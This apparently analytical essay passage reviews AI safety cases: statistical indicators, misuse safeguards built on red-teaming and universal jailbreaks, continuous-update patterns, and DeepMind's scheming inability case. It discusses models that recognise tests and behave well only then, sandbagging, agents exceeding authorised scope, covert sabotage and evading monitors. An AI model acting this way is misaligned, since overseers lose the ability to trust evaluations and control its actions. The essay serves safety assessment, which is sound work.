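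These figures assume that the tasks are a random sample and that the model's results on them are independent. In practice, many tasks draw on the same skills, so 40 tasks may provide only as much information as about 20 independent ones. Running the same 40 several times does not solve this, because it measures how much the model's results vary between runs on those tasks, not how well it would do on others.

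Retesting adds to the false alarms. If the developer reran the test every month with 40 new tasks, even a model whose true rate stayed at 1% would have a 99% chance of breaching the SPI at least once in a year. Staff who have seen several such breaches may start to explain them away.

#### Which claims to reopen

In an argument built like the cyber template, the 10% claim would be near the bottom. The developer would have to reopen the claims above it about a particular attacker, about conventional attacks and about cyber risk as a whole.

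The claim about novel attacks can stay as it is because it does not rely on this test. It is less clear whether the claims about stronger attackers can stay. If the developer tested only the easiest scenario, as the template allows, those claims depend on the same 40 tasks. A reviewer could easily miss this dependency because it links separate branches of the argument rather than a claim to the one it supports. A checkable argument would reveal it if somebody had recorded the link.

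In a vehicle, breaches low in the argument tend to be fairly harmless. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* explains that other safety mechanisms and margins usually stop the failure of one part from causing an accident. If a camera fails, the car may still have radar. A pure inability argument has no second mechanism, so losing one claim can remove support for everything above it. The developer could reply that 10% was a cautious threshold and that danger starts at 30%, but this is only convincing if it recorded the margin and the reasons for it before the test.

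It would also help to know how much more dangerous the model is if its true rate is 11% rather than 7%. Denney and Pai can ask this kind of question about their self-taxiing aircraft because their framework includes a risk model that connects safety measurements to operational risk. A language model developer has no such risk model, so it can tell that the argument needs attention but not how urgently.

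#### Who decides

Revision in the DSCMS is only semi-automated. In the example, software could recalculate the bound and mark the affected claims within seconds, but it could not easily tell whether the success was genuine. The model might have found a published solution, or the task might have been easier than labeled.

In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, a vehicle company's operations, safety and product development teams look for the root cause of an SPI breach and then choose a response. They can update the safety case or its SPIs, change the system, or restrict its operation, for example by lowering the vehicles' speed or keeping them out of certain areas. In an extreme case, they ground the fleet. How quickly they must act depends on how much the risk has risen and how many vehicles are on the road. A language model can have millions of users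 from its first week, so its developer would have little time to act.

These teams work for a company that wants to keep its product on the market, which makes it tempting, after one success in 40, to keep adding tasks until the bound drops below 10% again. The bound loses its stated confidence if the developer can stop whenever it likes the result, so the developer should fix the procedure in advance. For instance, it could commit to running 60 new tasks after any success and keeping the claim only if the model solves at most four of the full 100. A model with a true rate of 10% would pass the original test 1.5% of the time and solve at most four of 100 tasks 2.4% of the time, so its chance of passing by either route is below 4%. For a model with a true rate of 2%, the chance of losing the claim falls from 55% to about 5%. The developer would need people with the right skills to write 60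 more expert-level tasks that the model has never seen.

An outside assessor could check that the developer kept to such a plan. Vehicle developers already undergo similar assessments. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) describes a method that compares a developer's argument with safety cases that others have already reviewed and then rates the quality of the evidence. Wagner's team has used it on safety cases from several vehicle developers.

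With many SPIs, the number of decisions could become a problem. Lee and colleagues warn that dynamic safety cases can produce more operational evidence than anyone can process, and that the field lacks the standards and automation to manage it. One of the meta-SPIs for vehicles is designed to detect this problem, and is breached when an SPI fails again before staff have finished analysing its previous failure. The company should then take contingency measures without waiting for the backlog to clear.

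### Rare misbehaviour in use

Somebody has to rerun the test to update a capability score, so it is a live metric only in a loose sense. Propensity indicators seem closer to a live metric because every session with a real user adds data, but their thresholds are harder to set and interpret.

Take the invented claim that a model exceeds its authorised scope in fewer than one in 10,000 agent sessions. To support a claim that a rate is below $p$ with 95% confidence, a developer that sees no incidents needs

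$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

sessions, where the approximation holds for small $p$. For the 10% claim about cyber tasks, 29 tasks without a success would have been enough. For one in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 sessions without an incident. A thousand clean sessions would only show that the rate is below 0.3%, which is 30 times too high.

Frequent misbehaviour is much easier to measure. At GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% rate of simulated supply-chain attacks, the chance of seeing none in ten runs is only about 3%.

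#### Setting the threshold

At a million sessions a day, even an incident rate of one in 10,000 means 100 incidents a day. That may be tolerable if the typical incident is an agent opening a file it was not supposed to read, but not if the agent attacks another company. For serious misbehaviour, the developer might want a threshold of one in a billion, but supporting it would take three billion sessions without an incident. A threshold low enough to matter is therefore often too low to test before release.

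Makers of automated vehicles have the same difficulty. Wagner and Carlan say that all SPIs should hold when a vehicle goes into service, but admit that confidence in them is low then because there is too little data. They would allow a launch based on careful engineering, validation, a good safety culture and feedback from the road, with monitoring to build confidence afterwards. They also warn developers not to set low initial standards on the assumption that later updates will fix problems.

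This approach is reasonable as long as early failures are small and the developer can correct them. It transfers to minor breaches of scope by an AI agent, but not to misbehaviour that could do catastrophic harm the first time, because the data would arrive too late.

#### Reading the indicator

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to decide what a single incident means. Koopman and Kane discuss a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A vehicle's incident may be the one the budget allows or part of a worrying trend, and engineers can only tell which from the record of the whole fleet.

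The same applies to the budget of one in 10,000 sessions. If the true rate is exactly on budget, the developer has a 63% chance of seeing at least one incident in 10,000 sessions, an 8% chance of seeing three or more, and a 2% chance of seeing four or more. The first incident is therefore very weak evidence about the rate. If the developer waits for the fourth, it will have good evidence of a breach, but users will have suffered four incidents. For severe misbehaviour, it would be better to reopen the claim after the first incident, regardless of the statistical evidence.

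The count is less reliable than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, incidents can cluster, for example when many people copy a jailbreak on the same afternoon, and a monthly average may hide this. Second, the developer counts only the incidents that its monitor detects. If the monitor catches half of them, 30,000 sessions without a detected incident show only that the rate is below two in 10,000. The developer can estimate the monitor's detection rate by planting known examples of misbehaviour, but a capable model may misbehave in ways that do not resemble them.

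#### Models that recognise a test

The calculation so far assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose instead that it behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $q$ of them. If $p_{\text{test}}$ is the upper bound that the developer calculates from all its test sessions, the bound on the model's behaviour when it does not recognise a test is roughly

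$$p_u \approx \frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.9$, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean test sessions are informative, and the bound rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. As $q$ approaches one, the tests stop providing information about how the model behaves in use. The developer does not know $q$ and cannot learn it from more tests of the same kind, because a safe model and a model that recognises every test would both produce a perfect record.

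A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort its capability scores by sandbagging, but fine-tuning can partly correct this. Propensity tests have no equivalent remedy, because training a model to misbehave would change the tendency the developer wants to measure.

Data from real use avoids part of the problem because those sessions are not tests, but it depends on the monitor and arrives only after release. An incident in use can show that a claim about propensity is false. A clean record is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, so a developer should not replace the evidence the claim needed at launch with an unbreached propensity SPI.

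## A misuse safeguards case with a running estimate of risk

Once a model can give real help with an attack, its developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of doing so and has to rely on safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write out such an argument for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. It is a control argument, in the terms of the 2024 paper that Joshua Clymer also led. Three of the six authors (Robert Kirk, Kimberly Mai and Xander Davies) worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and the other three were at Redwood Research, the research programme MATS and MIT.

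The case builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published three months earlier. Under this guidance, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient together. The guidance covers safeguards that block harmful behaviour, safeguards that keep attackers off the system, and maintenance that keeps both effective. It also recommends that third parties gather or check the evidence. Developers still needed a way to decide how much protection is enough, and the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example case as one possible way to do so.

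### From red-teaming to expected harm

The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above a threshold $T$, measured in expected deaths, financial damage or other harm per year. Clymer and colleagues narrow this claim to one pathway and one kind of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

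To measure the safeguards, threat experts write a set of harmful requests, or safer substitutes. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers from the protected assistant, and the developer records how long each red-teamer takes to fulfil a given number of requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards.

The developer adds a time penalty instead of banning red-teamers' accounts, since bans would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. It estimates the penalty by having a second team try to get around the identity checks. Once the model is deployed, the developer retrains its safeguards against known weaknesses every 24 hours, but a red-teamer who found a general weakness could get through the whole list of requests in one afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three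 fulfilled requests, the most that experts think a novice could benefit from in a day.

The uplift model turns this effort into harm. Let $a$ be the number of attempts per year, $D$ the expected damage from a success, $p(t)$ the probability of success after time $t$, and $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers are willing to invest. The risk is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The developer calculates $R$ once for a world with the protected assistant and once for a world without any assistant. The difference is the uplift, which must stay below $T$. (The paper's printed formula for the world without an assistant contains the success curve for an unprotected one, apparently a misprint.)

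Safeguards enter through the success curve. If an attacker makes $Q$ requests per day and needs extra time $E(r)$ to get $r$ of them past the safeguards, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

where "pre" and "post" refer to the assistant before and after the developer adds safeguards. Suppose that an attack takes 60 requests at two per day, and that evading the safeguards takes another 45 days in total. The attacker then needs 75 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected assistant would have given after 30. The safeguards reduce risk only to the extent that people give up before day 75.

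### The estimate after release

Because the public may find weaknesses that the red team missed, the hypothetical developer follows three policies:

- Before release, it tests the model's capabilities and safeguards, and deploys only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
- During deployment, it keeps testing the safeguards. Red-teamers can search for months and use whatever weaknesses others have published or put up for sale. A bounty programme can do part of this work.
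- If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to correct the deployment. It improves the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

The estimate works much like a safety performance indicator, except that the developer calculates it partly from expert judgement.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary and say that the right length depends on how quickly an attacker could cause harm. They check it with a simulation in which novices start their attempts at random times and all safeguards suddenly fail. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. With the example settings, annualised risk crosses the threshold three months after the failure, so a month would be soon enough. Risk would cross the threshold sooner if attempts took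 less time. For attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, they concede that a developer probably could not respond fast enough, and they leave the problem open.

Only part of the estimate is updated after release, because the policies require the developer to repeat its safeguard tests then but mention capability tests only before release. If better scaffolding made the unprotected assistant more useful to attackers, $p_{\text{pre}}$ and perhaps $Q$ would be out of date, and more red-teaming of the safeguards would not correct them. Clymer and colleagues say that developers should revisit assumptions and threat models as conditions change, but none of the three policies sets a date or a trigger for this.

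### How long a weakness may stay open

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a model produces a deadline. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to misuse an assistant in a particular way. Safeguards make this so much work that only 2% persist, and 5% of those succeed. That gives $1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1$ success a year, counting only successes that would not have happened without the assistant. Then someone finds a weakness that makes misuse easier, and 20% persist. Until the weakness is fixed, successes occur at a rate of 10 a year.

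If the limit is two expected successes in the year, the weakness may stay open for $d$ days, where

$$1+(10-1)\frac{d}{365}=2, \qquad d=\frac{365}{9}\approx 40$$

The 40 days start when attackers begin to use the weakness. If the developer takes 25 days to notice it, only 15 remain for the repair, and a month's grace period counted from discovery would end on day 55. A second weakness of the same kind that year would have to share the same 40 days. The limit applies to the average number of successes, so if successes are independent and the average is two, there is still a 32% chance of three or more.

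The developer has to specify whether the limit applies to the year's total or to the current rate. In the example, the rate jumps to 10 immediately, so a limit of two on the rate would allow no delay. Clymer and colleagues apply their threshold to the annualised rate, but it still allows a delay of three months because attempts in their simulation take a long time, so successes increase gradually.

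The deadline is very sensitive to its inputs:

| Change to the example | Successes a year before and during the weakness | Days it may stay open (rounded down) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 and 10 | 40 |
| 500 would-be misusers | 0.5 and 5 | 121 |
| 1,500 would-be misusers | 1.5 and 15 | 13 |
| 2,000 would-be misusers | 2 and 20 | 0 |
| 3% persist before the weakness | 1.5 and 10 | 21 |
| 50% persist during the weakness | 1 and 25 | 15 |
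| Publicity doubles the number of misusers during the weakness | 1 and 20 | 19 |

### Attackers nobody has counted

The uplift model uses expert estimates of the number of attackers, which are hard to check because most people who consider an attack never tell anyone. The model also assumes that attempts are spread evenly over the year, and the simulation assumes that a published weakness does not attract more of them. News of a working jailbreak could easily attract more attempts, which would cut the deadline in the example by more than half.

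Clymer and colleagues reply that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This works for one or two inputs, but if the developer in the example doubled the number of attackers, the share who persist and the share who succeed, it would expect eight successes a year and could not release the assistant. They acknowledge that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

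The effect of effort on persistence is just as uncertain. The earlier attack takes 30 days without safeguards and 75 with them. If experts agree that 20% of would-be misusers would persist for 30 days, and people give up at a constant daily rate, about 2% would still be trying on day 75. If persistence is instead inversely proportional to the time required, 8% would be. The first assumption gives about one success a year and the second gives four, which is twice the limit. Experts could defend either assumption, and red-teaming cannot show which is right because it measures how long evasion takes, not how long a real attacker would keep trying.

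The model may also overestimate how persistent attackers are, because it includes only the assistant's effect on how much time they need. Identity checks and reports to the police might deter an attacker with plenty of time. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is still generally better than no model, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on its details.

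Researchers could measure the probability of success more directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should study people using a model and measure how much more harm they could do with it than with conventional tools. Such studies could improve the estimate of $p_{\text{pre}}$, although volunteers would have to work on safe substitutes for the real task. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates a similar quantity for cyberattacks by dividing the expected probability of success with AI by the probability without it. In its models, current AI raised the probability of success in all but two of the attack scenarios, assuming that attackers could access it. A developer would still need the red-team results to estimate how much its safeguards reduce this advantage.

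### Whether red-teamers resemble real misusers

Clymer and colleagues answer this point in the most detail. They want red-teamers to be better than novices, because the estimate is cautious only if they are. The developer hires contractors with proven skill, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors hold no shares in the company, since shares might tempt them to let a product pass. They can also take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, while a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages.

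These measures give good reason to think that the average red-teamer is more capable than the average novice. But novices can use a weakness that someone else finds and publishes, so the most capable user matters more than the average one. If each user had a one in 100,000 chance of finding a general weakness in a given month, a red team of 100 would have a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a million users would almost certainly find one. The second policy therefore lets red-teamers use what others have published, though they may then learn of a weakness no sooner than attackers do.

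Measurements suggest that the barriers are rising from a low level. According to the UK government, the time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable, and AISI found that the expert time needed was rising only for certain models and types of request. Several hours is also short compared with an attack that takes a month. Because a universal jailbreak also works for later requests, $E(r)$ barely grows after the first request, and most of the delay has to come from patching and bans.

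Patching works best when weaknesses are rare. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The developer of such a model could fix one weakness within the deadline without reducing the risk much.

Attackers may also keep their discoveries secret. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* uses a simple model of a strategic attacker who gains by waiting for more capable AI models, provided the jailbreak still works on them. At recent rates of progress, the attacker's best delay can be months or years. The result depends on how long jailbreaks keep working, and a novice is less likely to plan this way than a professional group. Still, a bounty programme that receives few reports is only weak evidence that no serious weaknesses exist.

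Testing bans separately from the other safeguards also has a drawback. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) points out that separate tests locate faults more precisely, but that components that work correctly alone can have weaknesses in combination. A developer using the example case would therefore need some tests of the complete system with real bans in force.

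The safety case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, partly on the evidence that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself. For cyberattacks, that evidence has weakened since 2025, because AISI has reported unsanctioned actions by AI agents.

### A suspension in June 2026

The third policy's last resort is to restrict access, which Anthropic has since had to do at very short notice. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. Anthropic had to keep out foreign nationals immediately but could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026) called this a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

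AI Frontiers attributes the suspension to an alleged jailbreak for a narrow range of cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considered it an edge case involving only routine defensive work, and that much smaller models produced the same result in the demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a separate model that screens requests, and it blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive.

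The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly. But a government order forced Anthropic to act, so the episode is weak evidence that a developer would do the same because of its own risk estimate. In the example case, the only evidence that developers will correct a deployment within a month is their policy of doing so. Clymer and colleagues also argue that safeguards will stay in place because no outsider is likely to remove them, but customers' complaints give the developer itself a reason to relax them.

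The dispute was also about how serious the weakness was. If other available models gave attackers the same help, the uplift model would count little or no additional harm. Anthropic later proposed a draft severity scale that rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4. The rating combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software vulnerability from 2021. It would have rated as severe when no other tool could find the flaw, but rates 0 today because every scanner detects it.

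A developer can use the scale without guessing the number of attackers. However, a rating of 3 does not by itself determine how many days the developer has to respond. To set and defend a deadline for each rating, the developer would still need to estimate how quickly harm accumulates while the weakness is open.

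## CSIRO's pattern for models that keep changing

The developer in the misuse example keeps testing its safeguards after release, but its policies don't require it to repeat the capability tests when the model changes. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed a safety case that a developer renews with every change. Six of the seven researchers work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO. Their paper offers four "patterns", outlines of an argument that a developer fills in for its own system. One, the continuous-evolution pattern, is for systems that people keep modifying and relies largely on comparing each version with the one before.

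### Operational evidence in the literature

The patterns draw on a literature review of 112 studies, collected up to August 2025. Lee and colleagues searched four digital libraries and followed citations from nine seed papers, including both 2024 papers and the cyber inability template. Of the 2,042 results, 77 passed screening. The references of selected papers added another 46, and the team then dropped 11 studies for low quality.

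The quality scores deserve little weight. The team rated each study on eleven questions, but in the published table the last 84 studies share five sets of ratings that repeat in almost unbroken order, which is very unlikely if each study was assessed separately. This probably did little damage to the sample, since at least two people checked each earlier screening decision.

Lee and colleagues sorted the studies by their claims, arguments and evidence, and looked for themes including gaps in post-deployment evidence. In their table, 42 studies explicitly use empirical evidence, such as tests, red-teaming and user studies. Only 17 use operational data, such as logs, drift reports and monitoring records. That count is probably too high, because it includes the DSCMS, which was still only a proposal.

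Arguments by comparison are rarer still. Nine studies explicitly argue that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline. The continuous-evolution pattern therefore depends on a type of argument that few AI safety cases have used.

### How the pattern works

To keep its case valid while the system changes, the developer makes two types of claim.

A contextual claim states the conditions under which the system is safe. One example in the paper limits a system to text inputs from internal sources and use by authorised employees. In the continuous-evolution pattern, the developer also ties these limits to a version and updates them when the version changes.

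A marginal claim compares the system with something else, in this case its previous configuration. The developer claims that the new version is at least as safe as the old one on relevant tests, without having to state how safe either is.

The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Three arguments support it, each with its own kind of reasoning:

- Control of the update (deductive): the developer followed a formal procedure for making the change and can return to the earlier version. If the procedure is sound and the developer followed it, the conclusion follows.
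- Comparison (inductive): the new version shows no statistically significant deterioration on safety benchmarks, compared with the prior version or an alternative system. The developer generalises from these tests to use.
- Continuing risk (statistical): safety performance indicators stay within bounds that the developer declared in advance.

The evidence includes regression tests (repeats of earlier tests on the new version), incident trends and logs of who approved the release. Each item needs a timestamp and an automatic link to earlier versions. An audit trail must also show that somebody revalidated the safety case and approved its new edition.

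Five kinds of change call for an update to the safety case: a new model, retraining, refreshed data, changed scaffolding and a connection to a new tool. The coding agent writing its own testing script would count as one of these changes. Between such changes, an indicator crossing its alert threshold can also show that the case needs attention.

However, Lee and colleagues do not grade the changes by size. A reworded system prompt and a complete retraining both count as "update U", and the pattern sets no minimum amount of retesting. It also gives no deadline for restoring the previous version after an indicator leaves its bounds. Better elicitation by outsiders is not on the list, so it would reopen the case only if it showed up in the indicators or the incident record.

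The owner of an application may also not know that its model has been updated. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that companies often build on models from outside suppliers, who can change them without notice. These companies cannot rely on announcements and would have to rerun a fixed set of tests at regular intervals.

### Who would build and check the case

Lee and colleagues propose three connected tools for keeping safety cases current:

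- Developers and system owners would use the builder. It takes in risk assessments to set out the claims and the evidence they need, then adds results from testing and monitoring. Each round of design or testing updates the case automatically.
- Government assurance bodies or accredited third parties would use the validator. They would check that the case is complete and consistent, that the evidence is authentic and that the controls still work. They could also compare the case with a standard such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.
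- Oversight organisations would use the registry, a store of validated cases shared across agencies and sectors, to compare systems and trace changes between versions.

The group was already working towards something like this when Lu (2025), who leads it, listed a "safety case factory" among its topics, along with marginal risks and dynamic evaluation. The 2026 paper describes the three tools as a proposal and leaves a software library of patterns to future work. It also suggests that language models could draft safety cases, though people would have to check the drafts because of the models' problems with accuracy and traceable evidence.

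The division of labour answers one objection to the DSCMS, that a company with a product to sell would be judging its own breaches. But the builder can produce a new edition after every test run, while an outside assessor needs time to read each one. If a developer changed its scaffolding every week, either the assessor would approve editions without much scrutiny or the approved edition would describe a system no longer in use. The paper gives no rule for which updates may go ahead before validation.

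### An AI reviewer for government tenders

The case study concerns bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third party. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring criteria in its prompt. The team did not train it on past decisions, since this would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

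No tender has a definitively correct score, so nobody could measure the model's accuracy. Lee and colleagues instead used another of their patterns, which covers marginal risk without ground truth (known correct answers). They define marginal risk as

$$MR = R_{\text{AI+human}} - R_{\text{human+human}}$$

and claim that the mixed pair is at least as safe, fair and reliable as two people. Both kinds of pair assessed 200 synthetic tenders. Two human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average, and a human and the model 2.8% of the time, so the marginal risk was −0.2 percentage points. The 2.8% was also below a limit of 5% that the team had set beforehand. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, and recommend continued monitoring of agreement and fairness.

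The result supports the more modest conclusion that the two arrangements were about equally consistent, since a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200. It is also less clear than it appears that the result meets the 5% limit. If each tender counts as either consistent or inconsistent, five or six inconsistent tenders out of 200 give an upper 95% bound of 5.2% or 5.8%, by the strict method applied earlier to cyber tasks. The team used bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and can give a somewhat lower bound. It also applied the limit to the mixed pair's own rate, whereas the pattern applies it to the difference between the two arrangements.

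Consistency is only a proxy for what a government wants from a tender review. A person and a model that both favour long, polished bids could agree with each other and still choose the wrong supplier. The paper's definition of risk also covers security, privacy and compliance, but the published figures cover only inconsistency. Synthetic tenders would not show, for example, whether a real supplier could hide instructions to the model in its bid.

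*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method behind this pattern, and four of its five authors also worked on the 2026 paper. It notes that the human baseline may be a long-standing process that people consider safe by convention, without data to confirm it. A marginal claim then carries the faults of the old process over to the new one.

The tender system is far simpler than a frontier model. It does one task, a second reviewer sees every bid, and the worst likely outcome is a bad contract. Two human reviewers are also a natural baseline for it. The developer of a general-purpose model would need many comparisons and would still miss some uses, because no existing process does everything the model does for millions of users.

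A frontier developer would also find it hard to claim parity between versions, because a new model is usually meant to be more capable. A claim of "no worse than the last version" on capability indicators will therefore be false for most releases. The developer could claim parity only for the risk left after safeguards, which would require an estimate like the one in the misuse case.

The study covers one version of one system, so it does not test the continuous-evolution pattern. If the government replaced GPT-4o with a newer model, it could compare the new model with GPT-4o, as the pattern suggests, or with two human reviewers, as before, and this choice would matter more with each further replacement.

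### When each version is only slightly worse

Developers have good reason to prefer marginal claims because marginal risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. The paper lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model, which changes with every release.

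Take an invented example in which a developer may release a new version if it is at most 5% riskier than the last. After $n$ updates, the rule allows a risk of

$$R_n = R_0(1+0.05)^n$$

where $R_0$ is the risk of the first version. Ten updates allow risk to rise by 63%, and fifteen allow it to double, although every single comparison was within the rule. If the developer also has to compare each version with the first one, the tenth update can be at most 5% riskier than the original. The 63% is a worst case. Risk would not climb steadily if some updates made the system safer, but it could if the developer kept making small sacrifices of safety for speed or cost.

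Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. In drug trials, a new drug often only has to be "non-inferior" to an existing one, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. *A victim of its own progress* describes how drug B can pass against drug A, and drug C against drug B, while small losses of benefit accumulate unnoticed. Its remedy is to base the margin partly on the original trials against placebo.

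The same thing can happen with software updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulates a manufacturer that keeps proposing new models, each worse on one measure of accuracy and better by half as much on the other. An approval rule that compared each proposal only with the most recently approved model consistently let quality decline. Two rules that required an acceptable result against all previously approved models limited the decline. A language model developer could make similar trades, such as accepting slightly more leaks of private data in exchange for fewer biased answers.

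The continuous-evolution pattern is looser than the 5% rule because it states no margin. It requires that there be no "statistically significant degradation", and a developer can meet that requirement by running a small test. Suppose the old version failed six of 200 safety tests. The new version would have to fail at least 13 of 200 to be significantly worse on a standard one-sided test at the 5% level, so a version with twice the failure rate could easily pass. The marginal-risk pattern is better here because the developer must show, with stated confidence, that any increase in risk is below a set margin.

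However, demonstrating a small margin takes many tests. The next table gives roughly how many tests of each version a developer needs for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that any increase in the failure rate is within the margin. It assumes that the first version fails 3% of its safety tests and that its successor is equally safe.

| Increase allowed per update | Tests of each version | Failure rate allowed after ten updates, each compared with the last version | The same, each compared with the first version |
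|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 160,000 | 4.9% | 3.15% |
| 10% | 40,000 | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 10,000 | 18.6% | 3.6% |

A developer that can run only 10,000 tests has to accept a wide margin, which does the most harm when the baseline moves. With a fixed baseline, 10,000 tests limit the failure rate to 3.6%, no matter how many updates follow.

A similar problem arises when every company measures its new model against the riskiest model on the market. Each release can then appear to add little risk while the total risk keeps growing. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares a baseline without modern AI, such as one limited to the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

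Lee and colleagues do not discuss losses that build up over many versions, though parts of their paper would help against them. The most relevant is the rule that indicators must stay within bounds declared in advance. If the bounds are absolute and never change, they cap the drift in whatever the indicators measure, but the pattern does not prevent developers from declaring new bounds with each version. The pattern also allows comparison with an alternative system, which could stay fixed across versions, but developers can choose the prior version instead. The paper's example of inductive reasoning compares an updated model with two predecessors that had each been in safe use for over a year, which is close to the rule that worked in the medical simulation.

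The proposed registry would keep the validated case for every version, so an assessor could apply a stricter rule and refuse an update that passed when compared with the previous version but failed when compared with the first. The developer would have to keep the first version able to run, since old test results cannot show how it would do on tests written later.

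## Google DeepMind's scheming inability case and its outside review

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the company's leading models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). The cyber template and the misuse example, by contrast, describe hypothetical systems, and CSIRO's tender reviewer does one narrow task. The DeepMind case concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They complain, among other things, that Google DeepMind set only an informal limit on how long the case would hold.

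### Two abilities a schemer would need

Phuong and colleagues make an inability argument, so they do not have to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro has good intentions. Their top claim is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They consider three threats during internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions.

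The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of its own deployment.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

With $H$ for severe harm, $S$ for stealth and $A$ for awareness, this becomes

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

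The logic is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Phuong and colleagues base the high bar for stealth on a comparison with employees. They argue that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The bar therefore depends on how well staff supervise the model. If they checked its work less carefully, a less skilled model could do harm, and the claim would no longer hold even though the model had not changed. This makes the case partly a control argument, an ambiguity that Barrett and colleagues also noticed.

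The case has some redundancy because the model needs to lack only one of the abilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer is 80% sure that a model lacks each one. If errors in the two judgments are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous is 4% if harm requires both abilities and 36% if either is enough. Barrett and colleagues think that either might be enough, for example when users give the model information that it would otherwise have to work out for itself, so they want the developer to show that both abilities are missing. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since a model that underperformed on purpose would distort both sets of results.

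### What the tests found

Phuong and colleagues used eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. In most of the awareness tests, an agent has to notice that a setting in its own configuration prevents it from finishing a task. In the stealth tests, it has to pursue a forbidden aim without arousing suspicion. The researchers concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. However, in the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection.

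Google DeepMind later ran the tests on Gemini 3 Pro. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges, though it elsewhere gives the number of stealth tests as five. The results were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, with notable gains on two awareness tests and a much lower score on one stealth test.

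Barrett and colleagues found that nine of the eleven awareness tests measure essentially the same ability, so the set provides only about as much evidence as three distinct tests. The method applied earlier to cyber tasks gives an upper bound of 24% on the true success rate of a model that fails eleven independent tests of this kind, and 63% if it fails three. Gemini 3 Pro passed three of the eleven, so its upper bound would be 56% even if all the tests were independent.

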